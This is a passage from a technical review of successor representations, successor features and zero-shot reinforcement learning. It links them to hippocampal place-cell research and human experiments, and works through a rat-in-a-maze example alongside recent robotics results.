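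This leaves open how the brain learns M. Kahn and colleagues point out that plain TD learning would need a separate error for every state the animal might visit, whereas dopamine neurons seem to broadcast roughly the same signal widely. Traces, which are fading records of recent states, could avoid this problem. When λ is 1, the errors largely cancel out over successive steps, and the brain can learn M without a broadcast error by strengthening connections between the trace and the currently active state, which is a form of Hebbian learning. However, the fitted values of λ in people were below 1, so Hebbian learning may not be the whole mechanism.

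### Place cells as predictions

The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, contains *place cells*, each of which fires mainly when an animal is in a particular place. The traditional view is that together they represent the animal's current location. *The hippocampus as a predictive map* (Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, 2017) proposed instead that each cell stands for one place and fires in proportion to how often, and how soon, the animal expects to be there.

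In terms of the successor representation, all the cells together represent the row of M for the animal's current state, while one cell's firing across the whole maze represents a column. For the rat in the small maze that always goes left from S through X to box A, the cell for A would fire at full strength in A, at 90% of full strength in X, at 81% in S, and not at all in Y, so the area where it fires stretches back towards the start.

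Recordings from animals that repeatedly run one way along a track show that the area where a place cell fires stretches backward, against the direction of travel, as the successor representation predicts. A cell whose firing depended only on the distance to the centre of its area would not show this skew. In an open space where an animal wanders in every direction, the theory predicts the familiar round area. Place cells near a new barrier also change more than those far away, which the theory predicts because a barrier changes the places an animal can expect to reach next.

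In the successor representation, rewards change predictions of future states only indirectly, by changing what the animal does. In an experiment by Hollup and colleagues, rats swam around a ring-shaped pool to a hidden platform. More place cells had firing fields centred in the section with the platform than in any other, and the section just before it had the second most. Stachenfeld and colleagues reproduced this pattern by assuming that the simulated animal lingered near the platform and always swam in the same direction.

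Stachenfeld and colleagues' model also predicted that place fields would be larger near the platform, but Hollup and colleagues had found that the fields were about the same size everywhere. Stachenfeld and colleagues acknowledged that the successor representation is "still an incomplete account of reward-dependent place fields".

The idea also applies beyond physical space. People in one brain-scanning study watched sequences of abstract pictures drawn from a hidden network with clusters, much like the one in Kahn and colleagues' task. Pictures from the same cluster evoked more similar activity in the hippocampus, and they also have more similar rows in a successor representation.

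### Evidence against a predictive hippocampus

Adding a barrier is a poor test of the theory because it changes both the shape of a space and the routes through it. Some neurons respond to nearby boundaries, and if these drive place cells, a new wall will change place cell firing whether or not place cells predict anything. *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity* reports an experiment that changed the connections between parts of a space while keeping its geometry the same. The place cells represented the rat's location in the whole space but not how the parts were connected.

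This is a direct problem for the theory, because a change in connections should alter a table of expected visits. One response is to look for the predictions elsewhere in the brain. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* describes a model in which place cells supply an ordinary map, and the subiculum, a neighbouring region that receives their output, learns to predict their future activity. Rats tend to run along walls and linger in corners, so the predicted activity in the model stretches along walls and into corners. Real neurons in the subiculum have similar firing patterns.

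Different parts of the hippocampus may also learn differently. As animals get used to an environment, place areas in a part called CA1 shift backwards, as the theory predicts, but those in another part called CA3 are more stable. *Impact of symmetry in local learning rules on predictive neural representations* describes a simulation that produces this difference if CA3 learns links between places regardless of the direction of travel. Its predictions then extend equally both ways, so its place areas shift less. If CA3 does learn this way, it can't hold the successor representation of an animal that always runs one way, which complicates the original idea. The evidence for the difference is mixed, because in new environments place areas shift in both parts, though more in CA1.

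### Predictions after a nap

Replay might also help the brain learn the table, as it helps the simulated agents in the previous section. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* models how networks of spiking neurons could learn a successor representation both while an animal moves and while it replays past routes. Much of the brain's replay happens during sleep. He, Büchel and colleagues (2026) looked for its effects in 26 people in *Sleep strengthens successor representations of learned sequences in humans*.

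The participants looked at 50 pictures in a shuffled order while He and colleagues recorded electrical activity from their scalps. They then learned a fixed sequence of the same pictures, with the categories in a regular order. After a chance to nap for up to two hours, they saw the pictures in a shuffled order again. Their only task during both shuffled viewings was to notice when a picture repeated, so they did not need the learned sequence.

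He and colleagues trained a classifier on the first recordings to recognise a picture's category from brain activity. When people saw a picture after learning the sequence, the classifier picked out the category that came next in the sequence more often than chance, but not the category that came before. The effect was stronger in people who remembered the sequence better before the nap. This looks like a forward prediction, and it appeared even though the task didn't require one.

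The link with sleep is weaker than the title suggests. People who spent more of their nap in slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage, showed stronger predictions. So did people whose slow brain waves were more closely timed with sleep spindles, which are brief bursts of faster activity. Both correlations were about 0.45, in a sample of 25. He and colleagues had no comparison group that stayed awake and did not measure the predictions between learning and the nap, so they can't show that the predictions grew during sleep.

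The recordings also can't distinguish a successor representation from a simple memory of what comes next. A successor representation would predict the next picture most strongly and the one after it a little less, but the classifier found no trace of the second picture. The method may not have been sensitive enough to detect it, since it could recognise only categories, not individual pictures.

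## Successor features and choosing among known policies

A successor representation table is impractical when there are many states, and it hardly works with images. A robot with a camera may never see exactly the same image twice, so it would start a new row at almost every step and rarely correct an old one. An agent whose position varies continuously has the same problem. Successor features avoid it by describing each state with a short list of numbers and predicting the sum of each number over future states.

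### From states to features

The numbers that describe a state are its *features*, φ(s) (phi). The method assumes that reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = φ(s)·w = φ₁(s)w₁ + φ₂(s)w₂ + …

Here w holds one weight per feature, and the dot marks a dot product. The *successor features* of an action, ψ (psi), are the discounted sums of feature values that the agent can expect if it takes the action and then follows its policy:

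ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s and a₀ = a

The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum:

Q(s, a) = E[φ(s₀)·w + γφ(s₁)·w + …] = ψ(s, a)·w

Value is therefore a weighted sum of successor features, with the same weights that combine the features into reward. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) presented this as an extension of Dayan's idea to continuous states. If every state has its own feature, which is 1 there and 0 elsewhere, ψ(s, a) is the action's row of M.

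In the rat's maze, only the boxes hold food, so three features are enough, one each for being in A, B and C. The successor features are (0.81, 0, 0) for L and (0, 0, 0.81) for R. With weights of (10, 0, 4), they give the same values as before, 8.1 and 3.24, from half as many numbers. The saving grows with the size of the maze, because the agent needs only as many features as there are places where the reward can differ from zero.

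Features can also stand for kinds of reward. *Reward Bases* describes an experiment in which rats learned to associate one lever with sugar juice and another with extremely salty water. When the experimenters deprived the rats of salt for the first time, the rats immediately approached the salt lever. An agent with one feature for sugar and one for salt could do this by raising only the weight on salt.

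The agent learns ψ by TD learning, with φ(s) in place of the reward, and learns w by ordinary regression on the rewards it receives.

Assuming that reward is a weighted sum of features limits which new rewards an agent can evaluate. Any single reward can be made to fit by using it as a feature, but that feature would be useless once the reward changed. Suppose an agent's only feature is temperature, and it is rewarded for staying close to 20 degrees. Ignoring discounting, one visit at 10 degrees and one at 30 add up to the same total as two visits at 20, so no weight can distinguish the bad route from the perfect one. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) warns of large errors with rewards of this kind. The method in *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead stores how often the agent can expect to meet each feature value.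 This works for any reward that depends on the features, but the agent again has to keep a prediction for every value.

### Learning features from images

In the maze, a person chose the features. Kulkarni, Saeedi and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to find them in raw images. A convolutional network, the usual type for images, turns each image into a list of features. Three further parts use this list. One is a set of reward weights w, another is a decoder g that tries to redraw the image, and the last is a successor network that outputs ψ(s, a) for each action. Training reduces three errors:

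- Reward: [R(s) − φ(s)·w]²
- Reconstruction: ‖g(φ(s)) − s‖²
- Successor: ‖φ(s) + γψ_old(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a)‖²

In the last line, a′ is the action with the highest value in s′ under the current weights. ψ_old is an earlier copy of the successor network, which the agent replaces from time to time so that the target doesn't shift with every update.

Training on the reward error alone would give poor features. In a large maze, nearly every image comes with the same small penalty, so a network could predict almost every reward using features that don't distinguish one room from another. The reconstruction error makes the features keep enough detail to redraw the scene. Training alternates between the reward and reconstruction errors, which shape the features, and the successor error, which changes only the successor network.

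Kulkarni and colleagues tested the agent on a grid maze and on a four-room map in the video game *Doom*, where it had to leave one room and collect an item in another. In both, it did about as well as a deep Q-network (DQN), the standard neural-network version of Q-learning. They then raised the reward at the maze's goal from 1 to 3 and let the agent relearn only w. Its value for the best action at the far corner of the maze quickly rose to the correct level. This tested the agent's value estimate but not its choices, because increasing the reward at the same goal gave it no reason to change its route.

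They also grouped states with similar successor features, using an agent that moved at random. The groups roughly matched the rooms of the Doom map, and the boundaries between them were mostly doorways, which are useful places for an agent to learn to reach. The random wandering made the results noisy.

### Why features can collapse

It would be simpler to train everything on the successor error alone, but that has a useless solution. Suppose the network gives every state the same features, c. The discounted sum of c at every step is c/(1 − γ), so the network can output that for every state and action. The successor error is then

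c + γc/(1 − γ) − c/(1 − γ) = c − c = 0

The agent has a perfect score and can't tell any two states apart. Researchers call this *representation collapse*.

Kulkarni and colleagues avoided constant features by not using the successor error to train the features and by training them to reconstruct the image, which constant features can't do. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (2024) describes a method with no decoder, which multiplies the successor features ψ by the reward weights w and trains the network on the error in the resulting value. Rewards differ between states, so constant features would leave a large error. The features are the network's internal description of the image, scaled to a length of 1. The agent holds them fixed while it learns w from rewards, because learning both at once made training unstable.

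Scaling the features to length 1 wouldn't be enough on its own, since a constant list can also have that length. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) combined scaling with reconstruction and froze the features after a fixed number of steps. The agent moved through a maze with continuous positions and had to limit its time in costly areas. It kept separate weights for rewards and costs, and adapted within a few interactions when the costs changed. The maze was simple, and Girstl and colleagues say it doesn't capture the difficulties that modern methods face.

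### Choosing among stored policies

New weights give the value of an old policy under new rewards. They don't give a better policy, which is why the rat with 20 pellets in B still went left. Barreto and colleagues proposed that the agent keep the successor features of several policies, each learned for a different task. When the reward changes, it learns the new w, evaluates every stored policy with it, and in each state picks the action that looks best under any of them:

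π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a)·w

This is *generalised policy improvement*. Barreto and colleagues proved that if every stored value is within ε of the truth, the resulting policy satisfies

Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

for every state and action, where Qᵢ is the true value under stored policy i. With exact values, the agent does at least as well as the best stored policy, wherever it starts.

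To see why, suppose first that the values are exact, and let Qmax(s, a) be the highest value that any stored policy gives to action a in state s. Suppose the agent takes a, arrives in s′ and chooses the action with the highest Qmax there. That action is worth at least as much as the one any stored policy would have chosen in s′. So making this one choice and then following the best stored policy is worth at least Qmax(s, a). The same argument applies at each later state. Each time the agent replaces a stored policy's choice with its own, the value stays the same or rises, so in the limit, when all the choices are its own, the value is still at least Qmax(s, a).

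With errors in the stored values, each round of this argument can lose up to (1 + γ)ε. Because later rounds are discounted, these losses add up to at most (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ). Comparing the estimates with the true values adds another ε, for a total of 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 this is 20ε, so errors of a tenth of a pellet could reduce the agent's return by two pellets.

### A second policy for the rat

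Suppose that on some earlier days B held 12 pellets and the other boxes were empty. The rat learned to go right and take the door to B, and it stored the successor features for that policy. Later it learned its present habit of going left, with the door to C as its choice in Y. These are the values it computes at S after each change:

| Change | Habit with C | Stored policy with B | Choice | True values |
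|---|---|---|---|---|
| B rises to 20 pellets | L 8.1, R 3.24 | L 8.1, R 16.2 | R | L 8.1, R 16.2 |
| X leads to C, and Y's usual door to A | L 8.1, R 3.24 | L 8.1, R 0 | L | L 3.24, R 8.1 |

With 20 pellets in B, the stored policy gives R a value of 0.81 × 20 = 16.2, so the rat goes right and then takes the door from Y to B. It passes policy revaluation on its first run without any search, but only because it had once learned to go to B. Without such a policy in its library, it would still go left.

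The stored policy doesn't help after the doors swap. The rat learned both sets of successor features with the old doors, so both predict that going left leads to A. Adding more policies from the same period wouldn't help either. The guarantee still holds, but it is too loose to be useful here, because the habit's values for the swapped doors in X and Y are each wrong by 5.4, which permits a loss of 108 pellets. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) proposes successor features that take the outcome of the first step as an extra input, alongside the task.

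Barreto and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy. If each stored policy is optimal for its own weights wⱼ, the loss under new weights w is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

where φ_max is the length of the longest feature list. The agent should therefore do well if it has already solved a similar task. This is a worst-case guarantee and can be very loose. The new weights (10, 20, 4) are about 13.4 away from (0, 12, 0), the closest task the rat has solved, so with exact values the bound allows a loss of 268 pellets. No run in the maze can earn more than 20, and the rat actually loses nothing.

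### Tests in larger tasks

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on a sequence of 250 tasks in a continuous space with four rooms. The agent picked up objects of three kinds on its way to a goal, and every 20,000 steps the reward for each kind changed to a new random value between −1 and 1. Their agent collected more than twice as much reward on average as a method that reused old policies without successor features, which collected about twice as much as Q-learning. Features learned from the first 20 tasks worked sooner than handmade features that predicted the reward perfectly. Barreto and colleagues suspect this is because the learned features were active almost everywhere and so gave the agent more to learn from.

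In a second test, a simulated two-jointed arm had to reach one of 12 targets. The agent practised on only four, but it also improved on the other eight without having learned policies for them. It had help from its features, which were the (negative) distances to all 12 targets, so it had been predicting its distance to every test target from the start. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) later replaced handmade features of this kind with the rewards of the training tasks.

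A library of policies grows with every task, so Barreto and colleagues suggest storing a new policy only when its weights are far enough from those already stored. *Universal successor features* replace the library with one network, ψ(s, a, z, w). As *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) explains, z specifies which policy to evaluate, and w describes the task. The network can then estimate successor features for a policy it has not trained on if similar policies have similar descriptions. This approach still assumes that the environment works as it did in training and that a single agent makes all the decisions. Methods that try to learn features and policies for every possible reward build on the same idea.

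### A model-free mechanism with a link to models

As long as the reward stays the same, successor features may add nothing to ordinary TD learning. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for learners whose estimates are linear in a fixed set of features. The successor error is a list of numbers, φ(s) + γψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a). Multiplying it by w turns φ(s) into the reward and each ψ into a value, which gives

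R(s) + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

This is the usual reward prediction error. A TD learner and a successor-feature learner that start with the same values and go through the same experience will therefore have the same values as each other after every step.

The rat's table is a special case of successor features. Earlier, the entry for A in its row for L reached 0.203 after two runs to the left, which makes L worth 2.03 if the rat knows about the 10 pellets. A rat that caches values, and starts by valuing each place at the food it holds, also values L at 2.03 after two runs. The two rats differ only if the food changes. Their agreement until then is a good reason to call the learning model-free, whatever one calls the table.

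An earlier study, *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert, Tellex and Littman, 2017), showed how much the policy limits transfer. An agent learned on a grid of 100 squares where the goal moved from time to time. When the goal moved by one square, the agent kept its successor features and relearned w, and its performance dropped much less than that of an agent that learned plain values. When the goal moved between the four corners, it still averaged 34.5 steps per episode, against 99.5 for the other agent. But each time the goal moved, the agent had gone back to choosing actions at random and then slowly become less random.

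Without that restart, the agent learned the route to the first corner and then ran out of time whenever the goal was at another corner. It succeeded again only when a goal like the first came back. Its successor features described a policy of heading for the first corner, and it couldn't find its way to another corner often enough to correct them. Lehnert and colleagues concluded that old successor features are only a starting point for learning a new policy. However, their agent had only one set of successor features. If it had stored a set for each corner's policy, generalised policy improvement would have let it return to any corner it had already mastered.

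Lehnert and Littman also found a link to model-based learning. Suppose the features sort states into groups, and the agent can compute the successor features of any state and action from the state's group alone. If those predictions and the predicted rewards are exact, all the states in a group must give the same reward for each action and have the same chances of leading to each group. These are the conditions for a one-step model that works with groups instead of states. The agent could recover that model from its predictions, much as it could recover T from M.

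They tested whether such groups carry over to new tasks, using a simulated lock with three dials of five digits. One dial was broken and spun at random, so grouping states by the other two dials cut 125 states to 25. On a new lock with a different combination, where one working dial turned the opposite way, the old groups helped a Q-learning agent learn almost as fast as groups made by hand. On a lock where a different dial was broken, the agent did worse with the old groups than with no groups at all. Reusing groups can simplify a new task, but the agent still has to learn it by trial and error, so this isn't the immediate adjustment that revaluation tests measure.

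### Do people reuse old policies?

The rat in the example chose between its old policies when the rewards changed, and people may do something similar. In *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025) asked 38 people to play a trading game in a brain scanner. On each trial, participants saw the current prices of three kinds of gem, some of them negative, and chose one of four cities. Each city held a fixed number of each gem, and participants learned these numbers by visiting the cities. The prices were the weights w, and the numbers of gems were the features.

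During training, the best choice under each of four sets of prices was always one of the same two cities, and participants learned to choose the best city 83% of the time. Four new sets of prices then made the other two cities slightly better. With prices of 1, −1 and 1, for example, the best city earned 200 and the better of the two familiar ones earned 180. Someone who knew all four cities would switch, whereas someone using generalised policy improvement would compare only the two policies that had worked before.

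On the new tasks, participants chose one of the two familiar cities 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they did, they chose the better of the two in 93% of cases, so they weren't simply repeating earlier choices. The scans were consistent with this, as a classifier could identify the better familiar city slightly more often than the 25% expected by chance, with 28% accuracy from activity in visual areas and 26% from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. People with a stronger signal in the visual areas also reused that city more often.

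Hall-McMaster and colleagues found no sign in the scans of the gem numbers that the theory says people should use to compare cities, though they had expected to find them in the medial temporal lobe and the orbitofrontal cortex. Only half of the participants fully matched the predicted pattern of choices. On one of the four new tasks, choices split evenly between the predicted city and the best one. Some people may have judged a new set of prices by its resemblance to an old one, which is closer to how a single network with the task as its input would generalise.

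Imperfect memory is another possible explanation. Participants had chosen each of the two unrewarding cities on only about 6% of training trials, so they may not have known them well. Those who remembered the gems in these cities less accurately also reused familiar cities more, so they could have been planning with an incomplete model. Participants also had little to gain from considering all four cities, since reusing a familiar one lost them at most 20 points.

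Each trial involved a single choice, so there were no future steps to predict, and the successor features were the same as the ordinary features. The study therefore tests whether people choose among old policies, but not whether they use successor features to evaluate those policies. Hall-McMaster and colleagues suggest using tasks with several steps. After such a task, a person with a partial model should be able to say what each stop on a familiar route contained, while a person who had stored only successor features should know only the total for the route.

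## Preparing for any reward in advance

The rat with two stored policies found the 20 pellets in box B only because it had once learned to go there. To be ready for any reward, it would need a good policy for each one. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) point out in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* that, in principle, an agent could list every possible reward function to some precision and learn the best policy for each. The list would be far too long, but its policies have a lot in common. For example, an agent that can get from a to b and from b to c can also get from a to c. *Zero-shot reinforcement learning* exploits this overlap. The agent trains without rewards, and when later given a reward function, it must produce a good policy at once, using only simple computations.

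### The successor measure

The table M has one column for each state. This doesn't work when an agent's position varies continuously, because the chance of landing on any exact point is zero. The *successor measure* uses regions instead. M(s, a, X) is the discounted time the agent can expect to spend in region X if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy:

M(s, a, X) = Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ is in X), with s₀ = s and a₀ = a

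The sum runs over all steps t. For a rat that goes right at S, the measure of the right-hand side of the maze (Y, B and C) is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, whichever door it takes in Y. If every region is a single state, the successor measure is the same as the table M.

To find the value of an action under any reward r, the agent divides the space into tiny regions, multiplies the reward in each by the time it expects to spend there, and adds up the results:

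Q(s, a) = ∫ M(s, a, ds′) r(s′)

The reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum of chosen features, as it does with successor features.

A neural network can't store a number for every region, so it learns a density, m, relative to the training data. If ρ is the distribution of states in the data, then M(s, a, ds′) = m(s, a, s′)ρ(ds′), and the value becomes an average over the data:

Q(s, a) = E[m(s, a, s′) r(s′)], with s′ drawn from ρ

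The density is high for states the agent will visit often relative to how often they appear in the data. The agent can estimate the average by sampling states from the data, without computing ρ.

### One vector for the future, one for each destination

The *forward-backward method*, which Touati and Ollivier (2021) introduced in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, splits the density into two lists of d numbers. The forward vector, F(s, a), describes where the agent will go after taking action a in s. The backward vector, B(s′), describes how the agent can get to s′. Their dot product is the density:

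m(s, a, s′) = F(s, a)·B(s′)

Only B(s′) and the reward depend on s′, so F can come out of the average:

Q(s, a) = F(s, a)·z, where z = E[r(s′)B(s′)]

The vector z summarises the reward in d numbers, regardless of the number of states. So far this is still a successor representation for a single policy, so it would fail policy revaluation like any other.

Touati and Ollivier solved this by using z for two purposes. It describes a reward, and it also serves as the label of a policy, π_z. The forward vector takes z as an extra input, so the agent's predictions depend on which policy it is going to follow. The method then requires two conditions for every z:

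- π_z(s) = argmaxₐ F(s, a, z)·z
- F(s, a, z)·B(s′) is the true density under π_z

If both conditions hold, the agent can compute z for any reward and follow π_z, which will be the best possible policy for that reward. The second condition ensures that F(s, a, z)·z is the true value of taking action a in state s and then following π_z. The first ensures that π_z always takes the action with the highest value. Changing a single action therefore cannot improve the policy, and in reinforcement learning a policy with this property is optimal.

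In the rat's maze, d = 3 is enough, as it was for successor features. With so few states, the rat can also leave out ρ and make z a plain sum. Let the backward vectors be (1, 0, 0) for A, (0, 1, 0) for B and (0, 0, 1) for C. With 10 pellets in A and 4 in C, z is (10, 0, 4), the list of rewards. The forward vector for going left is (0.81, 0, 0) for every z. For going right, it is (0, 0.81, 0) if z lists more pellets in B than in C, and (0, 0, 0.81) otherwise.

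An earlier section showed that no single row for room Y could give the room's best value under every combination of rewards. The forward-backward method has a different row for each z. With 20 pellets in B, z becomes (10, 20, 4) and the rat goes right. It also goes right with 12 pellets in B, unlike the rat with a random-policy table.

The agent still has to work out which door is better for each reward, but it does so in training, when it learns F for many values of z. When it has to choose at S, it calculates one dot product for each action and doesn't look ahead to Y. However, the network for F has to store the results of these comparisons for every reward the agent might face.

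### The training loss, term by term

The agent trains on recorded steps that contain no rewards. For each update it draws a step from s to s′ by action a, another state x from anywhere in the data, and a random vector z. It then picks a′, the action that π_z would take in s′. If F and B are correct, they satisfy the recursion for M, now written for densities:

F(s, a, z)·B(x) = 1{x = s}/ρ(x) + γF(s′, a′, z)·B(x), on average over s′

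The first term on the right counts the agent's present visit, and it has ρ(x) underneath because densities are relative to the data. The training loss is the average squared difference between the two sides, which works out as

E[(F(s, a, z)·B(x) − γF_old(s′, a′, z)·B_old(x))²] − 2E[F(s, a, z)·B(s)] + constant

F_old and B_old are slowly updated copies that keep the target steady, as in Kulkarni and colleagues' agent.

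The squared term makes the prediction for x from the present state match γ times the prediction for x from the next state. It applies to whichever x the agent draws, so a single step can improve predictions about many places. On its own, this term would be smallest if all predictions were zero.

The second term prevents that by increasing the predicted density of the agent's current state, s. It does the same job as the 1 that the tabular rule adds for the present state. The 1/ρ has disappeared because the agent draws x from ρ, so s comes up with frequency ρ(s), which cancels the 1/ρ(s). The agent therefore doesn't have to wait to draw x = s, which would never happen in a continuous space. The constant doesn't depend on F or B, so training can ignore it.

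Doubling F and halving B would leave every prediction the same, so the agent needs another training term that fixes their scale by keeping the components of B uncorrelated across the data and equal in size. The method needs no separate way to learn features. Touati and colleagues note that setting F and B to zero is not a solution, although it would be with the plain successor error. When actions are continuous, as with motors, the agent can't compare them all, so it trains another network to output the best action for each state and z.

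An agent can reuse the same recorded step to learn for any number of values of z, so preparing for more rewards requires more computation but no more experience.

### From a new reward to a policy

After training, the agent computes z by averaging r(s)B(s) over states from the training data. In Touati and colleagues' tests, it received 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. If the task is to reach a known place g, the agent can set z to B(g). To avoid other places on the way, it can subtract a multiple of their backward vectors from z.

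The agent can also head for the nearer of two equally good places by using z = B(g₁) + B(g₂). The best values for this task are not the sum of the best values for each place, because an agent can't go to both first, so a method that only added up the values of known tasks would get them wrong. The forward-backward method can get them right because F depends on the combined z. Touati and Ollivier showed this in mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the agent trained on screen images.

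These results still hold approximately when training is imperfect. Touati and Ollivier proved that if the density is wrong by at most ε on average, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 and a largest reward of 20 pellets, the shortfall is at most 6 pellets.

### Humanoids and a four-legged robot

Touati and colleagues tested 11 methods on 13 simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged body flip or reaching a point in a maze. They trained each method on existing recordings and compared it with TD3, a standard algorithm that learned from the same recordings but also received the rewards for one task at a time. On average, the forward-backward method reached 81% of TD3's score, and the best of the ten methods based on successor features reached 74%.

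Controlling a body with many joints is harder, because most random movement makes it fall over. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, trained a simulated humanoid with 69 controls. A *behavioural foundation model* is an agent that trains once, without task rewards, and can then produce behaviour for many different requests. Their model, Meta Motivo, accepts a reward, a pose to reach or a movement to copy.

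One extension of the forward-backward method also uses about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings of people. The agent turns each recording into a z by averaging the backward vectors of its states. Another network learns to distinguish the states in the recording from those that π_z visits, and the agent receives a bonus for visiting states that resemble those in the recording. The policy maximises F(s, a, z)·z plus this bonus, so training concentrates on movements a human body can make.

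Tirinzoni and colleagues compared their single model with specialist agents, each trained on one task with full access to its reward, pose or movement. Across all kinds of task, the single model averaged 73.4% of the best specialist's performance. On 45 reward tasks, it averaged 61% of TD3's score. It copied 83% of the movements it had not trained on, but reached the requested pose in only 48% of attempts, against 98% for the specialists. A larger version, with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million, scored 72% on rewards and 66% on poses. When 50 people compared videos of the reward tasks, they found the model more human-like than TD3 in 83% of cases.

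Training in advance makes Meta Motivo much faster than planning when it is given a new reward. An "oracle" planner, which didn't depend on a learned model, scored about 18% higher than the original Meta Motivo on the reward tasks, but took at least 30 minutes to produce ten seconds of movement. Meta Motivo took 12 seconds, mostly to label states with rewards and compute z. A planner that used a learned model took about five hours and got little more than half of Meta Motivo's score.

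The model did poorly on movements very different from those in its recordings, such as moving around on the ground, and it can't navigate a room or handle objects.

Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, later applied the approach to a four-legged robot, for which large motion-capture collections don't exist. They trained their agent in simulation without any outside recordings, then ran its policies on the real robot with no further training. Earlier work had done this with a humanoid robot, but had used motion-capture data. The main difficulty was getting the four-legged robot to explore well enough.

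### Gaps in the training data

An agent can only prepare for states its data covers. Tirinzoni and colleagues found that if the data lacks variety, training tends to collapse to a few policies that do poorly on the tasks people care about.

Hu and colleagues' agent collected its own data, which made the problem worse. When it explored by following policies for random values of z, its behaviour stopped becoming more varied and the robot dragged its feet. A bonus for natural movement stopped the dragging but reduced variety further, probably because standing still earned a high bonus. To fix this, they estimated how often the robot had been in each kind of state, chose rarely visited states as goals, and set z to the chosen goal's backward vector. As the rare states became common, the agent moved on to others. This explored better than the alternatives they tried in simulation.

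A mismatch with the data can also make the agent choose a poor z for a new reward, even if a better one exists. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) shows how to correct this without retraining. The expected density under π_z, averaged over starting states and multiplied by 1 − γ, is how often π_z would visit a state and action relative to how often they appear in the data. The agent can therefore estimate the return of any π_z by weighting the recorded rewards by this ratio. It starts from the usual z and makes small changes that raise the estimated return while staying close to the original. The paper reports gains over Tirinzoni and colleagues' method on the humanoid tasks. The agent again has to search when it learns a new reward, but only over one short vector, and once per reward instead of before every action.

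### Practising for the wrong rewards

An agent that trains without rewards has to guess which rewards it will face. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) points out that zero-shot methods usually don't train directly for performance on later tasks, because nobody knows the distribution of those tasks. Most draw z uniformly from a sphere, which treats every direction as equally likely.

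Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that drawing z at random wastes most of the training. A policy's return is the dot product of z and the discounted features it collects. If those features vary between policies in only a few of d directions, a random z will mostly point elsewhere, and all policies will get nearly the same return. Bendib et al. prove that the variance in return between policies, averaged over random values of z, is the total variance of their features divided by d. With d = 50, the variance in return is on average only a fiftieth of the total variance in features, so noise in training can easily hide the differences between policies.

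Their remedy is to take a stretch of recorded behaviour, add up its discounted features and scale the sum to length 1. The result is the z that gives that stretch the most reward. Training on these values improved zero-shot scores by 20% on average across several methods and environments. Tirinzoni and colleagues had already done something similar, drawing some values of z from motion recordings, some from goal states and the rest uniformly. The improvement depends on later tasks resembling the recorded behaviour, as they usually do in benchmarks.

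### Too few numbers

In the rat's maze, z needed only three numbers because the food was always in a box. It would need six to handle rewards in any of the maze's six states. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) showed that if rewards can depend on both state and action, exact vectors need at least as many numbers as there are state-action pairs. A continuous space has infinitely many pairs, so every practical version is an approximation.

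The approximation can still be very good for simple goals. Touati and Ollivier give the example of a ring of positions, such as the hours on a clock, where the agent can step either way or stay. Two numbers per position, the cosine and sine of its angle, are enough for the agent to reach any hour. If the agent is at 3 and the goal is 7, a step to 4 scores cos 90° = 0, staying scores cos 120° = −0.5, and a step to 2 scores cos 150° = −0.87. These scores rank the moves correctly, though they aren't the true values.

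Two equal rewards at opposite points, such as 12 and 6, have backward vectors that cancel, so z is zero and every move has the same predicted value. The agent would ignore both rewards, however large. Zheng and colleagues proved more generally that whenever d is too small, the error in the predicted best values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

In less extreme cases, the approximation blurs the details of a reward. In a four-room maze, Touati and Ollivier's agent with d = 25 often stopped just short of its goal. They noted that the method favours long-range structure, which is sensible if nothing else is known about the task.

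Long journeys pose a related problem, since a single pair of vectors has to cover every distance at once. Stojanovic and Proutiere (2026), in *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning*, split a task into stages, in which one policy chooses an intermediate state w and another heads for it. They proved that the value of going to w and then switching to a policy π follows from ordinary successor measures:

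V(s) + [M(s, w)/M(w, w)] × [V_π(w) − V(w)]

Here V and M are the value function and successor representation of the policy that heads for w, and V_π is the value function of the policy that takes over at w. The ratio M(s, w)/M(w, w) is the expected discount on arrival at w, so the formula adds the discounted gain from switching policies there. The agent can therefore learn to choose intermediate goals without a separate model of the environment. This method did better than versions without stages.

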